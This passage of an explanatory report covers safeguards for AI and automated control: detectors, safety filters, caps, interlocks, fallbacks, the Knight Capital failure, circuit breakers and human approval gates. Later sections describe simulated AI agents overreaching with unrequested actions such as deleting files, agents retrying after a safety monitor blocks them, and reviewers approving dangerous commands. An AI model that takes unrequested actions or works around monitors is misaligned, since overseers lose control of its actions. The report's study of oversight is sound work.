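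The detector's data also differed from the controller's. The detector's data came from random changes around one expert's magnet settings, while the controller trained on a set of beamline configurations with varied starting beams. The detector is meant to assess the controller's reliability, but it could classify a profile as familiar even if the profile is unlike the controller's training data.

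### Staying within the data

A detector of this kind responds after the system has left its training coverage. In 2022, Kang and colleagues presented Lyapunov density models, an attempt to keep a learned controller within that coverage. The models draw on a tool from control theory that rules out states from which a crash is inevitable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a drone flying fast towards a tree may be undamaged and still a metre away, but unable to turn in time.

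The model gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a score $G$. A high score means that the action is rare in the training data or leads to situations that are:

$$G(s,a) = \max\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G(s',a')\}$$

Here $P$ is how common the combination is in the data, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action taken there. The minimum selects the most familiar way to continue, and the maximum gives the rarest point along it. The calculation starts with the first term alone and repeats until the scores stop changing.

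Suppose a warehouse has 150,000 cans and the software considers ordering 100,000 more. That combination of stock and order makes up 1 in 100 of its records. But the order would lead to a stock of 240,000, and whatever the software did next, that combination of stock and action would appear in at most 1 in 10,000 records. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, a check of only the current step would allow the order. The Lyapunov density model would block it because it scores the order by the rarer situation that follows.

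If the model represents the data distribution perfectly and predicts the next state exactly, a controller that starts above the cut-off is certain to stay there. But engineers have to learn the model from the same limited data, so it can be wrong about the situations it is meant to prevent. Kang reports that a guarantee still holds but weakens as the learning errors grow. In simulations, including a lunar lander and blood glucose control, the learned version still did better than checking one step at a time.

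The formula also assumes that the controller's own actions determine the next state. It can keep the software from placing orders that lead to an unfamiliar situation, but it can't prevent outside changes, such as the marketing department printing a new label. The accelerator study four years later dealt with this kind of outside change, since something other than the controller moved the magnet. That study doesn't build on Lyapunov density models, and its method switches controllers only after the unfamiliar situation arises.

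### Ten thousand alarms a day

Suppose a company's system makes a million decisions a day, 100 of them on unfamiliar inputs. If its detector catches 95% of those and gives a false alarm on 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and 95 correct ones.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only one alarm in 106 is genuine. There are about seven false alarms a minute, and each either interrupts the system or adds to somebody's workload. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Raising the threshold that far would usually catch fewer unfamiliar inputs.

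A second detector can help. If it has the same rates as the first, and the company acts only when both raise an alarm, the pair catches about 90 unfamiliar inputs and gives 100 false alarms. But this assumes the two make unrelated mistakes, and a dirty camera lens could easily set off both.

Counting alarms over time is another option, because unfamiliar inputs often arrive together. False alarms average 417 an hour, and if they are unrelated to one another, chance will rarely change that by more than about 60. If a new label produces all 95 genuine alarms within one hour, the count rises to about 512, which is well above the usual range even though no single alarm can be told apart from a false one. An hour's delay is acceptable in a warehouse, but it makes the method useless in a car.

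Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would sometimes misjudge danger, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless. The label reader might classify a holiday can correctly, and stopping the line would then only waste time. At Yokkaichi, the controller's unusual valve movements worried the operators, but the product still met its standards.

The opposite error, accepting a faulty input, is more serious. A level sensor stuck at 40% sends a familiar reading, so every measure of distance will rate it as normal. To discover the fault, the system would need a second measurement, such as the volume of liquid added to the tank.

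## Fallbacks, limits and emergency stops

A float switch that closes the inlet valve when a tank is nearly full prevents a spill even if the level sensor is stuck at 40%. Safeguards like this restrict what a system can do, so they work even if nobody knows why the model is wrong.

### Caps on size and rate

A cap limits how much a system can do in one action or over a period. In the stock example, a label reader that recognised no cans (r = 0) made the stock grow by 90,000 cans a day. Capping orders at 20,000 cans a day would cut that growth to 10,000 a day, because customers buy the other 10,000. After 30 days the warehouse would have gained 300,000 cans instead of 2.7 million.

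A cap helps even more against a sign reversal, such as ordering a replacement for every holiday can. After three days the stock would be 120,000 cans instead of 1.35 million, because a cap makes growth linear rather than exponential.

On an ordinary day the software orders 10,000 cans, so the cap has no effect. But if demand really did surge to 30,000 cans a day, the stock would run out in eight days with the cap, whereas the uncapped software would keep it at 70,000. Someone therefore needs the authority to raise the cap, though it gives little protection if people raise it routinely.

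Limiting each action is not enough if the system can repeat it, as MCAS did. The warehouse could add a second cap of 130,000 cans ordered in any ten days. The software could still order 20,000 on a busy day, but if the label reader went blind, the orders would add an average of only 3,000 cans a day to the stock.

*The Overlooked Industrial AI Race* (Foster, 2026) recommends allowable ranges, rate limits and safe states that the AI model cannot override. In the warehouse, a separate program would enforce the cap by checking every order before it is sent, so that a fault in the ordering software couldn't remove the cap.

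### Independent interlocks

The float switch is an interlock, a device that blocks an action whenever a condition holds. It needs its own sensor, because an interlock that relied on the stuck sensor would get the same 40% reading.

Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, give a formula that shows where an interlock helps. In slightly simplified notation, the rate of severe harm is

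$$R \times P_E \times P_C \times P_S$$

Here $R$ is how often the system behaves hazardously, $P_E$ is the chance that such behavior leads to a critical event, $P_C$ is the chance that nothing brings the event under control, and $P_S$ is the chance that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

Suppose a learned controller wrongly keeps a tank filling ten times a year, and one time in ten the liquid gets near the top. If the float switch fails 1% of the time ($P_C$ = 0.01) and half of all spills injure someone, the expected rate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 injuries per year, or one every 200 years. Without the switch, $P_C$ would be 1 and there would be an injury every two years.

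If unfamiliar inputs made the controller's mistakes ten times as common, there would be an injury every 20 years with the switch. That may still be too often, but the switch would prevent 99% of the injuries no matter what caused the mistakes, unless it shared the controller's faulty sensor. In that case, $P_C$ would be close to 1 again.

Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, logic and valves for bringing the plant to a safe state. The standard for these systems is IEC 61511, the process industry's counterpart to the general standard IEC 61508. Each safety function has a safety integrity level, which specifies how reliable it must be.

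According to Hess and colleagues, traditional standards such as IEC 61508 define functional safety in terms of faults. A learned model that misreads an unfamiliar input may have no fault in this sense. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise because a working system isn't good enough for the situation. For vehicles with AI components, ISO/PAS 8800 requires logic that supervises and limits the AI, possibly with a backup that uses no AI.

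Foster would keep AI out of certified safety loops entirely. AI could propose improvements, and tested, predictable logic would enforce the hard limits. His article is an opinion piece in a trade magazine, but Yokogawa and ENEOS followed a similar principle at Yokkaichi, where the interlocks stayed active while the learned controller moved the valves.

Official advice on AI in industrial equipment is recent. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies issued guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Three months later, Foster wrote that there was still no single comprehensive standard for industrial AI safety.

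### Switching to a simpler controller

An interlock usually stops something, but many processes have to keep running. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, well-understood controller stands by while a more capable one runs the system. A monitor checks whether the system is still within the range of states from which the simple controller could keep it safe. If the system reaches the edge of that range, the simple controller takes over.

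This design is attractive for learned models because engineers don't have to prove anything about the capable controller. They need to prove only that the monitor switches to the simple controller in time and that the simple controller can handle the situation from there. Trane's buildings and the German factory used looser versions of it, with the old rules as the fallback.

Switching to a fallback in time is hard because harm can become unavoidable before it occurs. Hess and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall at that speed, even a perfect fallback can't prevent the crash.

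Switching back to the learned controller can also cause trouble. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may steer the system straight back to the edge of the safe region, and the two controllers will alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. The monitor can reduce chattering by waiting until the system is well inside the safe region before switching back.

### The condition a safety filter enforces

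A safety filter can also correct the learned controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. In a common design, the control barrier function, engineers define a safety margin $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The left side is how fast the margin is changing. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink at up to half its current size per second. At the edge, where $h$ is zero, it must not shrink at all. If a command would break the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

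For the vehicle, the margin is the distance $d$ to the wall minus the stopping distance, so $h = d - v^2/10$ at speed $v$. The distance shrinks by $v$ metres per second, and an acceleration of $u$ changes the stopping distance by $vu/5$ metres per second. The condition therefore becomes

$$u \le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 20 metres per second and with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the filter would allow the following:

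| Distance to the wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |

At 80 metres the vehicle may hold its speed, at 60 it must brake at half strength, and at 40 it must brake as hard as it can. The filter works without information about why the learned controller commanded acceleration.

The filter needs the right distance and braking strength. On an icy road that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 100 metres, so a filter designed for dry roads would start braking too late. Hess and colleagues assume that the system's state can be measured perfectly. The Cruise car had a false record of where the pedestrian was, and a filter that used the same record would probably have allowed the car to pull over.

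### When the safety filter is learned

The vehicle's margin depends on two numbers, but more complicated systems need many more. The standard method for finding every safe state divides the possible states into a grid. With ten numbers and 100 values for each, the grid has $10^{20}$ points, far too many to compute. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate the margin, which makes the safeguard itself a learned model that may be unreliable in states its training didn't cover.

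In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) tested five such filters in a simulation where a car had to overtake another while a third came the other way. The car's main controller drove forward and ignored both other cars. When a filter estimated that the next step would be unsafe, its own learned driving policy took over. The filters had the same design and training settings and differed only in their random starting values.

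Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. With each of five filters used alone, the failure rate was 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%. The four better filters differ by only a few trials, which could be chance, but the gap between 11 failures with the worst filter and one with the best probably isn't.

Tabbara and colleagues measured how much each filter tended to overestimate safety and subtracted a matching allowance from its estimates. The worst filter had the largest allowance, so it took over early, while the car was still far from the others. Its driving policy had trained mainly on situations where the car was about to get into trouble, so these early takeovers put the policy in unfamiliar states. They consider this a likely explanation for the failures, which would mean that the added caution made the filter less safe, but they did not test the explanation separately.

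They also combined all five filters. The combination failed in 4% or 6% of trials, depending on how it chose among the driving policies. This was about as good as the better filters, and nobody had to know in advance which those were. But the combination took over only when every filter rated the next step unsafe, so one overconfident filter could keep the others from intervening. A combination of just the first two filters failed in 12% of trials, compared with 8% for the first one alone.

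Learned filters can also be too optimistic. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies filters for robots that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions from camera images. Existing filters judge safety by the model's ordinary predictions. However, the camera can't measure how much oil there is when a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula, and the robot may flip the egg if there is less oil than usual. The paper's filter instead considers the worst outcome that is still plausible, which reduced failures from 44% to 13% in tests on a real robot arm.

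A filter that follows a formula has no training data for inputs to fall outside of, but it can't correct every error a learned controller makes. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a controller to steer a four-legged robot between obstacles. Before each command, their filter checks whether the robot could still stop without hitting anything, for 120 directions and 20 future moments.

Cinun and Hu then tested the simulated robot on layouts it had not trained on. The low-shift layout had a reversed route and more obstacles than the training maps. The medium-shift layout had narrower passages, and the high-shift layout had obstacles of new sizes and shapes with even tighter gaps. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

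| System | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller without a filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Same safety test, different calculation | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |

SAFTER did far better than the unfiltered controller everywhere, but at high shift it still failed in 38.6% of runs, through collisions, falls or contact with the boundary wall. Cinun and Hu's safety proof covers an idealised robot under continuous control, whereas the tested controller gave commands ten times a second. They don't report how many failures came from this difference. The last row shows a higher success rate than SAFTER's at high shift, but both figures varied by 10 points or more between groups of runs, so the higher rate may be due to chance.

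### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its software, which followed fixed rules, sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

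In July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code on its eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg.

Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. The cause was a programming and installation mistake rather than an unfamiliar input, but the loop resembled the blind warehouse. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

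Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't own. The unwanted trades went into an account with a limit of $2 million. If they built up at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so staff had to know it already, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy.

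Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would have revealed the fault almost immediately. Knight's price limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Before the opening, its systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

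Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency and no clear rule about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, has a wrong price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The chief executive has to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not noticing the drafting error.

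Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). A capital limit that worked would have kept the unwanted positions to a small fraction of their final size, though it would not have fixed Power Peg. The case also shows that having a rule is not enough, because Knight's own compliance review had concluded that the firm satisfied it.

### Price bands and trading halts

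A broker's limits don't help when many firms sell at once, each within its own limits, so exchanges have safeguards too. A price band forbids trades outside a certain range. If a share's reference price is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade it below $95, however many sell orders arrive. A trading halt stops all trading in one share, and a market-wide circuit breaker stops trading across the whole market.

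A halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense and gives buyers time to return. The five-second pause in the futures market in 2010 seems to have done this. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Researchers call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies moved by 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, it stopped for the rest of the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times of the halts:

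| Date | 5% halt | 7% halt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2016 | 1:12 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| 7 January 2016 | 9:42 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January the market opened at 9:30, and investors could trade for about 13 minutes all day. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker from the next day. It had been in force for four trading days, during which the market lost more than 10% of its value.

The small gap between the two triggers probably contributed to the problem. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so an investor who had planned to sell gradually during the afternoon had good reason to sell everything at once. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts thought the trigger levels were too low and too close together. The regulator's spokesman, Deng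 Ge, denied that the mechanism was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its negative effect had outweighed its positive one.

Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second data on index futures. As the index approached a trigger, sudden price jumps became more likely, but prices became no more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. Demand for immediate trades rose, while the supply of waiting orders didn't change significantly. They also examined an earlier period when the index moved far enough to trigger a circuit breaker but none existed. The distance to the would-be trigger had no significant effect on jumps in that period.

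This is reasonable evidence that some traders hurried, but it comes from only two days with halts, so it can't establish how much of the fall the circuit breaker caused. Earlier studies of other markets had mixed results. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. They note that individual investors dominate China's market, so the effect may be weaker where professionals do most of the trading.

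### A market-wide stop for AI trading

In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a design. She also asked whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, and whether the agents' goals could include public policy objectives, which might make a stop less necessary.

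A stop that applied only to AI would be difficult to operate. Exchanges would have to know which orders came from AI models, and many trading programs mix learned models with fixed rules. Exchanges would also have to recognise within seconds that the models were at fault, which would be hard because correct models would also sell in a real crisis.

An emergency stop for trading algorithms might also remove buyers, as firms' own pauses did in the flash crash of 2010. If learned algorithms account for most share trading, as the estimate cited by Anand and colleagues suggests, switching them all off could leave very few orders. Halting all trading avoids this problem, but China's experience suggests that traders may rush to sell before a halt, and a program could learn to do the same from past halts without being designed to.

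Measures that slow trading might do less harm. For example, an exchange could limit how fast each firm's AI programs can sell, which would lower the loop gain while leaving their buy orders in place. Nobody has tested this on a real market of AI traders, but simulations like the Bank's could at least show whether it has obvious flaws.

### When stopping is unsafe

A label reader or an ordering program can usually stop safely for a few hours, though shops eventually run out of stock. For other systems, stopping can be the most dangerous option. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing. A chemical reactor that produces its own heat may overheat if an emergency stop also switches off its cooling pump.

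Safety standards for vehicles therefore distinguish between "off" and "safe". Hess and colleagues explain that designers must specify the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate. When the vehicle is about to leave those conditions, or has left them, it should carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as pulling over. But the right manoeuvre depends on the situation, which the vehicle may have misread, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over.

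Stopping can also harm others. When Virginia's data centres switched to backup power, they protected their own equipment but together disturbed the grid. A trading halt prevents further sales at low prices, but it also keeps investors who need cash that day from selling. And stopping doesn't undo what has already happened. When Knight stopped its router, it still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions, which it had to close at a loss.

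A fallback can also stop working while it sits unused. Power Peg had been idle for nine years when it restarted, and nobody had noticed that a change elsewhere in the program had disabled its counter. A backup controller that takes over once every few years could fail for the same reason, for example if engineers have replaced a pump or changed a sensor's units since its last test. Plants can reduce this risk by regularly switching to the fallback on quiet days when the learned controller is working well and can take over again if the fallback fails.

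## Human approval of automated actions

An automatic fallback responds only to conditions its designers anticipated. A person may know something that no sensor measures, for example that the marketing department has just printed new labels. Many companies therefore place a human approval gate in front of some actions, which holds each action until a person accepts or rejects it.

### Four arrangements and what silence means

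People use the phrase "human in the loop" for at least four arrangements. The differences matter most when the person is asleep or busy.

| Arrangement | How it works | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The system proposes an action and waits | Nothing happens |
| Time-limited veto | The system announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone objects | The action goes ahead |
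| Referral of exceptions | The system carries out ordinary actions and asks about the rest | Ordinary actions go ahead and exceptions wait |
| Supervision with power to stop | The system acts at once while a person watches | The system carries on |

Suppose ordering software wrongly requests 100,000 cans every evening from Friday to Sunday, while the planner is away until Monday. If the planner must approve orders before they go out, three requests are waiting on Monday. Under a one-hour veto or supervision, all three orders have already gone out. Under referral, the result depends on whether the software classified the orders as exceptions, and it may not have if it misread the situation.

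When an automated action goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, inattention can count as approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 experiment on manipulative websites, participants oversaw Operator, an AI agent that uses websites for people. Letting the playback of its actions continue counted as approval and skipping counted as disagreement, so a participant who had stopped paying attention was counted as approving everything.

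Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, originally needed its users' approval before running commands or changing files. In its newer "auto mode", a second model checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous, and the agent then tries something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to requesting the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the program is running without an interface, it shuts down instead, because nobody is there to approve the action. Shutting down is reasonable for a programming job, but not for a system controlling a chemical reactor that needs constant cooling.

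### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly must make decisions with very little of this background.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the model, such as a photograph of the warehouse. Otherwise a false stock record will mislead the reviewer as well as the model.

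Automation takes away the practice that operators need to stay competent. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched a screen for years may have become inexperienced again, and may repeatedly overcorrect when something has already gone wrong. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they rarely have to take over.

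Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI were apparently unsure they had it. The process also needs a safe state to stay in until the reviewer decides. A production order can sit in a queue overnight, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 2.4 kilometres during a two-minute review.

### Reviewer capacity

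The detector in the earlier example raised 10,094 alerts a day, of which 95 were genuine. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 336 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Each reviewer would see 240 alerts in a shift, and only two or three would be genuine.

A company with ten reviewers could check 2,400 alerts a day at this pace. If reviewers had to approve each action before it happened, the other 7,694 alerts would pile up, adding more than three days' work to the backlog every day. If actions went ahead unless a reviewer vetoed them, the system would act on those alerts without anyone reading them. To keep up, the reviewers could spend only 29 seconds on each alert, which may not be long enough to open the stock record.

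Adding staff doesn't solve the problem of attention. Bainbridge cites 1950 research by Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alert queue is busier than that, but a reviewer would wait an average of three and a half hours between genuine alerts. Bainbridge also observed that making people keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

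### Choosing which actions to hold

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a two-minute review costs $2. If one small order in 10,000 is wrong and each wrong one loses $500, the expected loss is 5 cents an order, so reviewing them all would waste money. But if one large order in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong one loses $100,000, the expected loss is $100 an order. A reviewer who catches only half of these mistakes saves $50 an order on average, far more than the $2 the review costs.

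Human approval suits actions that are large, irreversible or unusual. A mistake does more harm when the action is large or irreversible, and mistakes are more likely in unusual situations. If a company made a million automated decisions a day and 200 of them met one of these criteria, five reviewers working eight hours each could spend 12 minutes on each decision.

Requiring approval only for large actions leaves the same gap as capping the size of single actions. If orders above 10,000 cans need approval, software that orders 9,000 cans every hour will order 216,000 cans a day without approval. This can happen without any attempt to evade the requirement.

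The gate should therefore also limit total orders, like the ten-day cap in the earlier example, but let a person approve more when demand really surges. The total should include orders from every program, since ten programs that each stay just below their own threshold could still fill the warehouse.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), distinguishes two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, such as by approving an unnecessary order, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

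Automation bias has been linked to complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because other tasks compete for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Automation bias can also affect teams, so a second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives an idea of how large the effect is. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

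| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, so the figures don't predict how many errors a real product would cause in a hospital.

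The table compares only good and bad advice, but a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals suggests that bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong recommendations in the study reduced accuracy below the level without AI, while correct ones increased the probability of a right decision tenfold. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't grow tenfold. If people were right half the time without AI, multiplying the odds by ten would raise that to 91%.

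According to the same review, people defer more when a recommendation is hard to verify. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and some increase trust in wrong recommendations. Both findings suggest that approval gates work less well on unfamiliar inputs, where recommendations are often hard to verify.

### People overseeing AI agents

Recent experiments have tested people overseeing AI agents on multi-step tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread evidence of the defect.

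A better display may not be enough to make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they saw a long list of the agent's steps and summaries. The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

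In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on the actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven. The third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

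| Group | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Referral by a model | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who reviewed every action spent about eight seconds on each. They let through 40% of the unrequested actions, though not all of these approvals were clear mistakes. Most reviewers allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome, but about a third allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

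The standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. The approval rate could be high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests, but this can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to this group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

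The largest of these tests comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

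Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, which gave them less reason to be careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so people who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

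### What an approval rate proves

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% in its earlier article. A rate this high is consistent with people clicking without reading, but it doesn't prove that they do. Here are three imaginary reviewers who each handle 1,000 requests:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
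|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 | 97% |
| Rejects harmless commands | 0 | 0 | 30 | 97% |

A company can tell these reviewers apart only if it knows how many dangerous requests they received. One way to find out is to plant a known danger, as in the study of 1,053 testers.

The two results together suggest that most real rejections have little to do with danger. If Claude Code's users rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands and never rejected a safe one, a rejection rate of 3% would mean that 22% of all requests were dangerous, which is implausible for a programming assistant. Either users reject many commands that are merely unhelpful, or they are more careful with their own projects than the testers were. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since the agent may have started making better requests.

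Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. The figure doesn't measure how well they detect danger, since a rejected plan may only need a small change. Still, it supports asking for approval when the agent chooses its overall approach. The agent may depart from an approved plan, and a reviewer who has approved one may check the individual steps less carefully.

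Frequent approval requests also encourage people to remove the approval step. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current as of 27 July 2026, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

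- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

According to an online edition of *Article 14*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Ordinary stock-ordering software would probably not count as high-risk.

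Article 14 requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so supervision by someone who can stop the system may be enough. The strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

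Article 14's duty concerning automation bias looks weak, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it. The article also sets no minimum decision time or maximum workload. Its effect will depend largely on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the stop button exists, while an experiment could measure how often people press it when they should.

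### Is human approval workable?

In a June 2026 speech about AI agents in trading and payments, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Existing rules in these areas were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and she suggested that more sophisticated governance might be necessary. Her statement does not rule out requiring human approval for some actions.

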